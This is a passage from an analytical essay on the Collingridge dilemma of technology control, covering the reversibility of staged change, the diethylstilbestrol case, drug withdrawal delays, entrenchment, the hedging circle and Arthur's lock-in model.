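# The Collingridge dilemma and whether staged change can still be reversed once it has been tried

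## Collingridge's argument and the question it raises for change in stages

The Collingridge dilemma concerns when a society can control a technology. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know how it will affect them. By the time they know, industries, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is expensive and takes years. David Collingridge, a researcher at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Britain, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control.

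Collingridge worked in science and technology studies, the study of how technical change and society shape each other. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, date his active research from the late 1970s to the early 1990s and identify two major influences on it. He took fallibilism from the philosopher Karl Popper. This is the view that error is an unavoidable part of human judgment and that reasoning proceeds by exposing mistakes. He took incrementalism from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. This is a preference for small changes that the people affected keep adjusting as they go. His later books applied these ideas to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

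Governments already had an official remedy for the problem addressed in Collingridge's 1980 book. It was called technology assessment, and it meant trying to work out what a new technology would do to society before society committed itself to it. The United States Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and European countries, including the Netherlands, later set up their own. *Aligning sustainability assessment with responsible research and innovation* describes the aim as reducing the losses from learning by trial and error by anticipating social and technical trouble. Early technology assessment assumed that experts could forecast the consequences, at least as probabilities, and leave politicians to choose among policies. Collingridge doubted that anyone could make such forecasts. He counted whether we can control our technology among the "most pressing problems of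 our time", but he did not think forecasting was the way to answer that question.

### The argument, premise by premise

Collingridge states the dilemma in a single sentence on page 19 of the book. Attempting to control a technology is difficult, he writes, "and not rarely impossible". In the early stages, when the technology can still be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences to warrant" doing so; by the time the consequences show, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) quotes the sentence in full in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Genus and Stirling shorten it and omit "not rarely impossible", which matters because those words make the claim that control is impossible fairly often but, by implication, not always.

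Collingridge's own illustration is the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have altered how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on a finite fuel or the changes in social life. Seventy years later, the bad effects were plain and the car was very hard to change. In the book's preface, quoted in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*, Collingridge explains that by the time a technology's bad effects are plain, it is "often so much part of the whole economic and social fabric" that control becomes extremely difficult. Collingridge called this process entrenchment, in which other technologies, institutions and habits adjust to the one in question.

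Collingridge repeatedly called the difficulty a dilemma but never wrote it out as one. Croy does so twice, once in terms of a technology's early and late stages and once in terms of two strategies, predicting consequences and reacting to them. Combined with the two conditions Collingridge sets for avoiding harm, the argument runs as follows.

1. To avoid a technology's harmful effects deliberately, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology so as to avoid them.
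2. Any attempt at control comes either before wide use has revealed the effects or after.
3. Before wide use, nobody can know the social effects well enough to justify control. (The knowledge premise.)
4. Once people know the effects, control has become costly and slow. (The power premise.)
5. Therefore any attempt at control either lacks the knowledge that would justify it or meets high cost and long delay.

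Collingridge's conclusion follows from his premises, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Croy's version by stages ends with control being either "not possible" or "not feasible", which goes further than Collingridge's sentence does. A government in 1908 had the power to restrict cars but lacked a good reason to, and control that is costly and slow is still control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience has refuted the extreme reading, on which society can never adequately control a technology's risks, but that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread. In one of its examples, car exhaust, industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulation caught up. The article counts this as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible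 loss.

Croy's own objection is to the claim that every attempt at control comes either too early or too late. He argues that knowledge arrives by degrees. The electric car of 1990 was in some sense a new technology, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car. Most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so one can "slip between the horns" of the dilemma.

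This is a good objection to premise 2 as it stands, but it does not settle the matter, because change also becomes harder by degrees. The existence of a middle period does not show that people in it know enough to act while change is still easy. For some technologies they may, but for others change may have become too difficult before the knowledge is of much use. Croy has in effect turned the dilemma into a question about how fast a society learns compared with how fast it loses the ability to change course.

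### Three assumptions beneath it

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind Collingridge's argument. The temporal assumption is that a technology moves along a line from science through development to the market, so one can tell an early phase from a late one. The knowledge assumption is that the only knowledge that matters is factual prediction of consequences. The power assumption is that control comes from actors outside the work, such as politicians with central authority to pass and enforce laws, and not from the researchers who take part in it.

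Liebert and Schmidt think that all three have become hard to defend. Much research now has practical purposes from the outset (they call this "technoscience"), so the public can debate those purposes before the consequences are known. Knowing what people intend to do with a technology is useful, but the knowledge premise concerns unintended effects. The purposes of car makers in 1908 were well known, for example, but nobody could have predicted smog from them.

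Their point about time is stronger. They note that Collingridge is not very specific about what he means by "early" and "late". The vagueness does no harm in the case of the car, where the two snapshots are seventy years apart. But it matters a good deal for anyone who proposes to change things gradually and look at the results along the way, because that person is always somewhere between the snapshots and needs to know where.

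### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge used the dilemma to show why he needed a theory of how to decide under ignorance, not to prove that control is hopeless. In decision theory, people decide under risk when they can list the possible outcomes and assign them probabilities. The usual advice, which Bayesian decision theory works out in detail, is then to pick the option with the highest expected gain. Under ignorance, they cannot list all the possible outcomes. Collingridge held that decisions about new technologies are made under ignorance, and that it is then better to ask how easily a decision could be corrected than whether it is the best one. He called this ease of correction corrigibility, and based most of his practical advice on it.

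Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, makes the same point about Collingridge's intentions, crediting Liebert and Schmidt with it: Collingridge does not suggest getting hold of the future through knowledge, and envisages "a kind of ongoing control that keeps the problem from arising". Many who cite him have sought to anticipate the future instead. Genus and Stirling examined the literature on responsible innovation, a movement in research policy that asks scientists and funders to anticipate and discuss the effects of their work. They found that writers in this field often cite the dilemma without engaging deeply with the arguments around it. These writers tend to invoke it as a reason for consulting the public earlier or exploring more scenarios. They pay little attention to much of what Collingridge recommended, such as keeping several technical options alive and limiting the dogmatism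 of experts. Genus and Stirling read the literature critically but did not tally citations, so their finding is better evidence that writers often do this than that they almost always do.

The misreading matters because it hides one of two possible responses. Van de Poel (2015) describes both in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. Most approaches of recent decades have tried to improve anticipation so that designers can avoid harms. The alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, as an experiment, while monitoring its social effects and using the findings to improve both the technology and how it is introduced. Van de Poel traces this idea to Lindblom, to the philosopher John Dewey and to Popper, who preferred "piecemeal social engineering" to revolutionary change. Nordmann goes further, arguing that societies need no grip on the future at all and that they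 learn by trying something new, observing what happens, adjusting and observing again.

### Judging time and the reversal window

Trying a change, observing its effects and adjusting is an attractive approach. But people can adjust only if they learn something while adjustment is still possible, and nothing in the approach guarantees that they will.

A society could divide a large transformation into stages, each a bounded step that people live with and judge before they take the next one. The transformation might be the spread of a technology, the rebuilding of a city or the reform of an economy. The most demanding case is a transformation planned with the help of advanced AI, which might propose steps faster than people can live through them. Does dividing the change into stages avoid Collingridge's dilemma, or does each stage become locked in before anyone can tell whether it was good,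 so that the society faces the dilemma again at every step?

Two quantities make the question more exact. The judging time of a stage, *J*, is how long it must last before people can judge its effects with reasonable confidence. Its reversal window, *R*, is how long after the stage begins people can still undo it without more expense or disruption than they would accept. A stage avoids the dilemma only if *J* < *R*. Both terms are simplifications introduced here, not Collingridge's own.

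The inequality restates the two main premises for a single step of change. A long *J* represents the knowledge premise, and a short *R* represents the power premise. If *J* is longer than *R*, the dilemma holds for that stage as it did for the car. Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient for reversal, since a council or parliament may learn in time that a step was a mistake and still fail to act.

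The simplification has limits. Confidence and the cost of going back both grow gradually, so somebody has to choose how much confidence is enough and how high a cost is too high. People who gain from a stage will set these thresholds differently from people who lose by it. A single stage also has many effects, which take different lengths of time to judge. Van de Poel gives the example of nuclear energy. More than fifty years of operation have made it much less experimental, but they provide very little evidence about whether its waste can be stored safely for the required period of up to 10,000 years.

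Suppose that a town council closes a shopping street to cars for a one-year trial, using planters and temporary signs. Drivers take some weeks to find other routes, so the first month's traffic counts are misleading, but the pattern settles by the sixth month. Shop takings vary with the seasons, so the council needs all twelve months to compare them with the previous year's. The judging time is therefore about a year. At first, the council could reopen the street in a day by removing the planters. Over time, the bus company redraws its routes, cafés sign leases because they can put tables outside, and some households sell a car. Suppose that after two years, reopening the street would disrupt more of these arrangements than the town would accept. Because the judging time is shorter than two years, this stage escapes the dilemma, and the council has about twelve months to debate the results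 and act on them.

This is easily spoiled. If the council signs a contract in the third month to dig up the roadway and lay paving, the reversal window shrinks to three months, and the rest of the trial produces results that are expensive to act on. A smaller stage, such as closing the street only on Sundays, stays reversible for longer but teaches less, because shoppers and drivers may treat one day a week as a curiosity and change nothing else. The trial may also give a good answer about traffic but not about rents. If residents worry that a pleasanter street will push up rents until the older tenants have to leave, they may need five years of rent records to find out, and the two-year window will have closed long before then.

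## What can be known before a technology is widely used

In the street-closure example, the residents who fear rising rents know what to look for and only have to wait for the records. Other effects are harder to learn about, because they appear only once many people adopt a change or because nobody has thought of them. So whether the knowledge premise holds depends on the kind of effect and on what people do not know about it.

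### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, used the word "uncertainty" only for cases in which several outcomes are possible and nobody can measure their probabilities. Uncertainty in this sense lies between risk and the ignorance that concerned Collingridge. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, recommends distinguishing all three.

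A single trial can involve risk, uncertainty and ignorance. The council can estimate from weather records how many wet Saturdays will keep shoppers away, which is risk. It knows that rents may rise but has no comparable towns to help it work out the odds, which is uncertainty. It may also be unaware of some effect that nobody in the town has mentioned, which is ignorance. More study does not always move a question from ignorance towards risk. Stirling holds that new findings often unsettle what people thought they knew, a point that *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* discusses.

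The philosopher Dominic Roser thinks the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. As *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises him, policymakers almost always have some probabilities, if only their own best guesses, and should use them when they have nothing better. This is persuasive for the rents, where the council can make a guess and revise it, but guessing helps much less with ignorance. A government can put a 10% probability on "some serious harm that nobody has listed", and that may be a good reason for caution, but a doctor cannot use the number to decide which organ to examine. Not knowing what to observe is therefore a separate problem from not knowing the odds, and it matters because the purpose of a stage is to observe effects.

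Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025) object in *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* that the European Union's AI Act assumes providers can quantify risks in advance, even though the social effects of advanced AI and quantum computing are quite uncertain.

### Why a small trial can miss an effect

A trial cannot show effects that appear only after it ends, however many people take part. A five-year trial will not detect an illness that takes fifteen years to develop. *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports* attributes gaps in the safety evidence from clinical trials of new medicines to short exposure, small samples and participants who are too similar.

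Other effects depend on how many people adopt the technology. Suppose a navigation app offers drivers a shortcut through side streets. The main road always takes 30 minutes, while the shortcut takes 20 minutes when empty and one minute longer for every 100 cars an hour that use it. In a trial with 50 drivers an hour, the shortcut takes 20.5 minutes and saves each driver 9.5 minutes. Once everyone has the app, drivers keep switching until the shortcut is as slow as the main road, which happens at 1,000 cars an hour. The app then saves nobody any time, and the people who live on the side streets have 1,000 cars an hour going past. Even a ten-year trial with the same 50 drivers an hour would not show this, because each driver would still save 9.5 minutes.

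Let *Y*(*d*, *s*) be the outcome for a person, where *d* is 1 if that person uses the technology and 0 if not, and *s* is the share of the population that uses it. A small trial estimates *Y*(1, *s*₀) − *Y*(0, *s*₀), with *s*₀ close to zero. A society wants to know how *Y* at *s*\*, the share that wide release will bring, compares with *Y*(0, 0), the outcome before anyone had the technology. The two comparisons agree only if other people's use does not affect a person's outcome.

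A technology's effects often change when it becomes widely used. If software lets one accountant do the work of two, a single firm that tries it can take on more clients and keep all its staff, but when every firm has it there may not be enough clients to go around. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of genetic enhancement of children, which might set off a competitive arms race because an advantage over other children disappears when they all have it. Wide use can also change norms. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) gives the example of the contraceptive pill, which changed attitudes to premarital sex and women's place in the workforce. A clinical trial could establish that the pill prevented pregnancy, but it included too few women to change what employers and parents expected of women in general.

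Finally, a trial can miss an effect that is already present because nobody measures it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists several environmental harms like this, including photochemical smog, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators. In each case people could identify and measure the material involved but did not know how it did damage. A household trial of refrigerators would have given nobody a reason to study the stratosphere. A longer trial can catch effects that appear late, and a larger one can catch effects that a small trial misses, but neither helps much with this problem unless it also brings in people who look at different things.

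### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature birth. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed to it, counting both the women and their children. In the 1940s, two researchers, Smith and Smith, reported fewer miscarriages among women who took DES, but according to *Maternal exposure to diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy and increased breast cancer risk*, their study was neither randomised nor blinded. In 1953 a clinical trial at the University of Chicago found no benefit in preventing complications of pregnancy. Doctors nevertheless kept prescribing DES for this purpose until the early 1970s, according to *Long-term cancer risk in women given diethylstilbestrol (DES)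 during pregnancy*.

*Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* describes how doctors at a Boston hospital discovered the harm caused by DES. Within three years, they diagnosed seven cases of vaginal cancer in women aged 15 to 22, an age group in which they had never seen it. They investigated the patients and their families and found that the mothers had taken DES while pregnant. Arthur Herbst and his colleagues published the link in 1971, and that November the US Food and Drug Administration advised against giving the drug to pregnant women.

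According to *Cancer of the vagina* (2021), most of the cancers appeared between the ages of 14 and 22. In a perfect trial begun in 1940, the first cancers would have been expected in about 1954. A trial that ended before the daughters reached adolescence would have found almost none, too few to reveal the danger.

The rarity of the cancer, clear cell adenocarcinoma, was another obstacle. The National Cancer Institute estimates that the daughters had about 40 times the usual risk, but that only about 1 in 1,000 of them developed it. A trial with 1,000 treated mothers would have produced about 500 daughters and an expected half a case. Even if the researchers had followed every daughter to adulthood, they would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no cases. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would have required about 3,000 daughters, and so about 6,000 treated mothers. The cluster in Boston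 stood out because the disease was otherwise almost unknown in young women. If DES had instead slightly raised the rate of a common cancer, doctors would not have noticed from individual patients. The evidence on breast cancer in the daughters is still mixed. Some American studies found about twice the usual risk after age 40, while a European study found no difference.

Other common effects appeared even later. By the National Cancer Institute's figures, 33% of exposed daughters were infertile, against 15% of other women, and 53% had a premature delivery by the age of 45, against 18%. A few hundred daughters would have been enough to show these differences, but only once they were old enough to try for children. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) found higher rates of the cancer in most age groups between 40 and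 69 among women born from 1947 to 1971, when doctors were prescribing DES, than among women born earlier. The margins of error are wide, and the researchers knew only when the women were born, not whether their mothers had taken the drug. It thus took about twenty years to detect the first cancers and longer to detect infertility. After eighty years, some effects still cannot be judged, and researchers are now studying the grandchildren.

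A shorter trial might still have given a warning, if anyone had known what to examine. In the 1970s the French obstetrician Janine Henry-Suchet looked for vaginal adenosis, a tissue abnormality that often precedes this cancer, because of the cancers found in the United States. She found it in infants whose mothers had taken DES but not in infants exposed to another synthetic hormone.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

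Some evidence of the dangers of DES was available from the beginning. *Are the Effects of DES Over?* (Zamora-León, 2021) reports that studies from the late 1930s onwards showed that DES could cause tumours in the genital and breast tissue of mice. Charles Dodds, the chemist whose team first made it, opposed its use in women and suggested that it might cause cancer.

This weakens the knowledge premise, but how much depends on which knowledge is meant. Dodds did not predict cancer in the daughters of women who took DES, and regulators hear many warnings, some of them wrong. The 1953 trial is a stronger reason to think regulators could have acted. It gave doctors good evidence that DES did not prevent miscarriage, and without a benefit, even a vague suspicion of harm justified stopping its use. Control was therefore warranted seventeen years before anyone published reports of the cancers. The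 knowledge premise concerns only knowledge of harmful consequences, and the case for control after the trial had little to do with that knowledge.

Even published reports of cancer in the daughters of women who had taken DES did not persuade everyone. For *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter*, Fillion and Torny (2021) interviewed doctors, activists and affected families in France. When Herbst presented his findings there in 1972, most of the leading gynaecologists present refused to believe that their own patients were in danger. Henry-Suchet wrote to the members of the national college of obstetricians and gynaecologists suggesting that they examine exposed daughters, and by her account three replied. The French drug monitoring system had developed around poison centres and focused mainly on acute and rapid effects. The official prescribing guide stopped recommending DES for miscarriage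 only in 1976, and warned against its use in pregnancy from 1977. Early warnings about leaded petrol were similarly disregarded.

Data on medicines in general show how typical this is. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' databases, reference books and medical journals for medicines that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn because of suspected harm, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, they recorded the years of its launch, the first report of the harm and its first withdrawal in any country. The table gives the median intervals in years, with the range for the middle half of the medicines in brackets.

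| Interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of harm | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

Part of the six years between the first report of harm and withdrawal was spent judging the evidence and part was a failure to act, but the data cannot separate the two. In 71% of cases the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients, and such reports rarely settle whether the medicine caused the illness. However, Onakpoya and colleagues found that medicines whose harms came to light faster were not withdrawn any faster afterwards, which is hard to explain if the delay was only for lack of evidence. Regulators also disagreed, and 179 of the medicines left the market in only one country.

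Intervals are shorter for newer medicines, and Onakpoya and colleagues credit better monitoring for some of the improvement. But the true lags are probably longer than the table suggests. The search ended in 2014, so a medicine launched in 2000 could enter the study only if it was withdrawn within fourteen years. The slowest cases among recent medicines are therefore missing, as are all the harmful medicines whose effects nobody has yet recognised.

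### What can be inferred in advance

Some effects of a new technology can be predicted before it is widely used, because much of what it does is not new. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that new products and processes mostly do harm through familiar flows of energy and material, such as exhaust gases and industrial waste. Even radical inventions involve the same chemical elements. An engineer can therefore estimate the pollution from a new engine before it is sold. Most of the great successes in environmental and safety regulation in the forty years before the article appeared involved risks of this type.

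Analogy with familiar technologies raises a serious objection to the knowledge premise, which assumes that an unfamiliar technology has unfamiliar effects. But analogy cannot predict harm from a mechanism that nobody has identified yet, as with the ozone layer, and it is of limited help when the harm depends on how millions of people respond. Analogies can also mislead in detail. Researchers can follow several generations of mice in the time a human child takes to grow up, and exposure to DES made tumours more likely even in the granddaughters of treated mice. The granddaughters of women who took DES have so far shown no significant increase in genital tract cancers, but they are still young, so it is too early to say whether the mouse results apply to people.

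Governments and researchers have developed methods to anticipate effects that depend on human behaviour. In a Delphi survey, organisers question a panel of experts in several rounds and let them revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. Scenario writers describe several possible futures and work backwards to the decisions that might lead to each. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends that regulators also take seriously disciplined speculation about how people might want to use a new capability, with the uncertainty of the guesses stated explicitly. All these methods rely on expert opinion, and experts may be wrong about how everyone else will behave.

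Rahwan and colleagues propose a method they call science fiction science, which studies behaviour directly, before the technology exists. Researchers choose a technology that seems likely to arrive, build a simulation of it, assign participants at random to different versions, and record what they do as well as what they say. The simplest simulations are written descriptions, and more elaborate ones use mock phone apps or virtual reality. In "Wizard of Oz" experiments, a hidden person plays the part of the machine. In one, participants took orders from a robot boss whose blinking was automatic but whose decisions came from experimenters watching through cameras.

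The best-known example concerns self-driving cars. From 2016, the three researchers and their collaborators asked people how a car should behave when it cannot avoid a collision and must endanger one person or another. As citizens, participants wanted cars that would save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred cars that put their passengers first. In the Moral Machine, a later online version, people from around the world made over 40 million choices between two accidents. Each choice varied several features together, such as the number and age of the people at risk, so that the researchers could estimate how much weight people gave to each one. Regulators can learn from such surveys, before there are many cars to regulate, that a rule voters approve of may put off buyers.

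Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge the method's difficulties. Participants may be unable to imagine how they would behave in an unfamiliar future. Researchers may also simulate the wrong technology, as when surveys around twenty years ago asked people how they felt about nanotechnology that would enhance their mental abilities, and nanotechnology did not develop in that direction. Society may change in the meantime too, as when the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Better simulations help only with the first of these problems. Rahwan and colleagues support their claim of usefulness mostly by pointing to their work's influence on debates and legislation about self-driving cars, which does not show that people later behaved as the experiments predicted.

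To limit these problems, they recommend studying technologies that have at least a small working prototype, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. For example, researchers could test whether people would accept parents choosing the traits of their embryos, but could hardly test how such choices would change the stigma attached to the rejected traits over decades. For AI, they recommend studying limited applications, such as automated medical triage, rather than scenarios in which AI transforms a whole civilisation.

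These restrictions are sensible, but they exclude most of the effects that a small real trial would also miss. Rahwan and colleagues cite the novelist Frederik Pohl's remark that good science fiction should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". A laboratory experiment with a few hundred people can study drivers' choices, but it cannot produce a traffic jam. Rahwan and colleagues suggest exploring larger-scale effects with computer models, including simulations in which AI programs stand in for people. Such models can show what would follow if people behaved in a certain way, but researchers still have to find out whether people do. The method can identify some effects that nobody had thought to measure, so that a council can watch for them during a stage.

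### What a stage of a given length can reveal

An effect becomes visible during a stage if it appears before the stage ends, enough people take part for a few cases to occur, adoption is wide enough to cause it, and someone is recording data that would show it. If an effect occurs in a fraction *p* of users, a stage needs roughly 3/*p* users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The table applies these conditions to four imaginary stages.

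| Stage | Can reveal | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| One year, 300 volunteers | Rapid reactions that affect 1 person in 100 or more, faults, first changes of habit | Rarer harms, slow illnesses, congestion, changed norms |
| Ten years, 3,000 volunteers | Harms to 1 person in 1,000 that appear within a decade | Effects on the next generation, anything that depends on wide use |
| One year, a whole town | Congestion, local changes in trade and travel | Slow illnesses, changes in national labour markets |
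| Twenty-five years, a whole country | Illness in people exposed before birth, changed norms and careers | Effects on grandchildren, harms whose mechanism nobody has looked for |

Every stage leaves some effects undetected, and how much it misses varies a great deal by field. For medicines, figures from Onakpoya and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Among medicines launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, about a quarter had a first report of the harm within a year of launch, about half within four years and about three quarters within ten. These figures overstate how much a cautious stage would reveal, for two reasons. They omit the medicines whose harms were slowest to emerge, and the reports came from products on open sale, which far more patients were taking than would take a medicine in a trial.

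The council can compare *J* with the reversal window for the effects it already knows to watch. For effects nobody has named, it can only look at how long unexpected effects took to appear after comparable changes, and if there are no close precedents, it may have no good estimate. A longer stage catches more of the late effects. The council has to let more people join to catch effects that depend on scale, and those people will arrange their lives around the change during the stage.

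## Entrenchment, lock-in and irreversibility

The power premise depends on people arranging their lives around a stage, but "costly and slow" describes the result only loosely. The phrase doesn't make clear why the cost rises, or whether it falls on a government that wants to end the change or on each person who wants to leave it.

### Three definitions and four hard cases

Let *c*(*t*) be the cost of restoring the earlier state *t* years after a stage begins. Entrenchment, the adjustment of the rest of society to the change, raises *c*(*t*). The reversal window closes when *c*(*t*) passes the highest cost that people would accept. A change is irreversible only if nobody can restore the earlier state at any cost, so that *c*(*t*) is infinite. Much of what people call irreversible could still be reversed, but at a higher cost than they would accept.

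A technology is locked in when people no longer choose an alternative because past adoption has made it harder or more expensive to switch, or more beneficial to stay. It is not lock-in when people abandon an alternative simply because it is worse. Hardly anyone buys an icebox today, for example, but people would still choose the refrigerator if both came on sale tomorrow with no previous users.

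Entrenchment and lock-in can each occur without the other. If thirty students keep their class notes in one messaging app, a newcomer will join it whatever she thinks of its design. The app is locked in but not entrenched, because no law, building or business has adjusted to it. In a city with ring roads, car parks and distant suburbs, the car is deeply entrenched, but it is not locked in if a third of commuters still take the train.

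Whether a change can be reversed depends heavily on how one describes the earlier state, even for extinction, which looks like the plainest case of irreversibility. A government can import another large grazing animal to a valley that has lost one, but no amount of money will bring back the lost lineage, with its genes and the migration routes that calves learned from their mothers. People who want a change to go ahead therefore have a reason to loosely describe what it would destroy, while those who would miss it have a reason to be strict.

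The usual keyboard layout is locked in but not irreversible. Anyone can select another layout in a computer's settings in a minute and learn it in a few weeks, but few people do. A motorway network is harder to classify because it combines several conditions. Warehouses stand at its junctions and commuters have bought houses that are useless to them without it, so removing the whole network would be enormously expensive, though still possible. Cities have pulled down single urban motorways. However, the loss of any ancient woodland that the builders cleared is irreversible.

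A published recipe for a weapon fits Collingridge's account worst of all. Nobody can delete every copy or make every reader forget it, so publication is irreversible from the first day, even if no institution has adjusted to it and nobody has used it. The reversal window is zero, so no stage can be short enough to judge the publication while it can still be reversed. A government may still be able to limit the damage, for instance by restricting the materials that the recipe requires.

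### What raises the cost

A post on the blog Technology Liberation Front objects that discussions of the Collingridge dilemma have an air of technological determinism, the idea that technology moves forward whatever society wants. It argues that history contains too many counterexamples for the strong form of this idea to be right. But entrenchment doesn't depend on technological determinism, because people cause it by building, learning, buying and lobbying. Only some of the effects of these actions wear off with time.

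Capital already spent is the easiest cause of entrenchment to analyse. Suppose electricity from a planned power station would cost £60 a unit, £30 for construction and £30 for fuel and staff, while a cleaner source would cost £40. Before construction, the cleaner source is £20 cheaper. Once the station opens, the construction money is gone either way, so the choice is between £30 to run the station and £40 to replace it, and it is reasonable to keep the station running. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown in advance. Such options are easier to abandon. If only £10 of the £60 had gone on construction, running the station would cost £50 a unit, and its owners could still save money by switching to the cleaner source.

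Sunk capital wears out. After thirty or forty years the station needs replacing and the choice is again between £60 and £40, so a lost chance to reverse the original decision can return. Often it doesn't, because the station belongs to a system of complementary technologies whose parts wear out at different times. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. A company replacing its track will lay the old gauge again because its own wagons and its neighbours' lines still fit it. When the wagons wear out, it will buy new ones to fit the track.

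Skills are renewed in the same way. Older workers retire, but younger ones learn whatever their employers' equipment requires, and employers buy equipment that workers can use. Habits, such as driving to the supermarket on Saturdays, involve no asset to write off, but they still make it harder to go back because people plan other things around them, such as where to live and which job to take. A change in values is different because it can leave people with no wish to go back.

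Interests are a different kind of cause because they affect a society's ability to act as well as the cost of acting. Control requires legal, political and managerial capacity, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, and firms that depend on a technology can use their money and contacts to weaken the political part. *Entrapment in large technology systems* illustrates this with the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant, a British plant that reprocessed spent nuclear fuel. It argues that financial and political commitments can keep an inferior technology going long after its owners should have abandoned it, especially where producers and the state are close, but that nobody would invest in anything so risky without such commitments. A government that tried to remove this cause by refusing all such commitments would therefore have to do without large projects.

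Vested interests also slow judgment. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A few experts can dominate a field, opposing sides rarely have equal money for research, and official secrecy can protect important facts from criticism. The knowledge and power premises are therefore not independent, since an industry that grows up around a stage makes it more expensive to reverse and may also lengthen the time needed to judge it.

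Falling prices do not always undo lock-in. Hasberg (2020), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, asks why fossil fuels remain entrenched while the cost of renewable energy is plunging and climate policies are widely known. Hasberg looks for the answer in the ways of thinking shared by people who plan energy and information infrastructure, which prices and new findings do not directly change.

### The hedging circle

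Planners can entrench a technology by being careful. Collingridge called this process a hedging circle, and his example was energy supply. Planners forecast demand generously because they regard a shortage as the error to avoid. Their system has little variety, so they can add supply only by building more of the large central power stations they already have. These take years to build, so planners must order them early. Once the stations are running, consumers use more because supply is plentiful. The high forecast then appears to have been right, and the planners make the next one in the same way.

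An example with invented figures shows how this can happen even when planners act sensibly. Suppose they see only a 25% chance that demand will grow fast. If it does and they have not built large stations, the shortage will cost £10 billion. If it grows slowly and they have built them, the idle stations will cost £2 billion. The expected cost is £2.5 billion if they do not build and £1.5 billion if they do, so they build for a future they think unlikely. Now suppose they could cover a shortfall quickly with insulation and small local generators, so that a shortage would cost only £1 billion. The expected cost of not building falls to £0.25 billion, and they should wait. The large stations seemed the safe choice only because planners had no other way to cover a shortfall.

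Evidence from the United States supports half of Collingridge's circle. The Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research organisation, found that for at least a decade planners had overestimated demand by an average of one percentage point for each year ahead, so that a ten-year forecast was more than 10% too high. It estimates that errors of this size lead to billions of dollars of spending on unneeded power stations. Planners do lean towards building, but the circle also requires demand to follow supply, and in those years demand did not rise enough to make the forecasts come true. Even so, the money spent on the unneeded stations was sunk, and their owners had a reason to keep them running.

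Planners now face the same decision over data centres. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth* describes how PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, lowered its forecast of demand growth only weeks after expectations of a boom had produced record prices in an auction for generating capacity. If planners overestimate demand, consumers pay for equipment that is never fully used, and if they underestimate it, the electricity supply may become less reliable. Politicians and companies increasingly describe building data centres as a matter of economic competitiveness and national security, which makes a shortage look worse and strengthens the argument for building capacity that may not be needed.

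### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The hedging circle needs a planner, but the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a technology can become locked in without one, when each person chooses sensibly. He worked out the idea in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He starts from the premise that many technologies have increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each becomes more valuable to the next person as more people adopt it. Arthur identified four sources of these returns: scale, learning, adaptation and network effects (Pearson, 2016).

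In the model, people arrive at a market one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half of them, the R types, value A at 10 and B at 8. The other half, the S types, value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for both types.

Let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers who have chosen A and B so far. An S type gets 8 + 0.1*n*<sub>A</sub> from A and 10 + 0.1*n*<sub>B</sub> from B. She chooses A, despite her natural preference for B, if 0.1(*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>) is greater than 2, which means A leads by more than 20. R types prefer A anyway, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. In the same way, B takes the whole market if it leads by more than 20.

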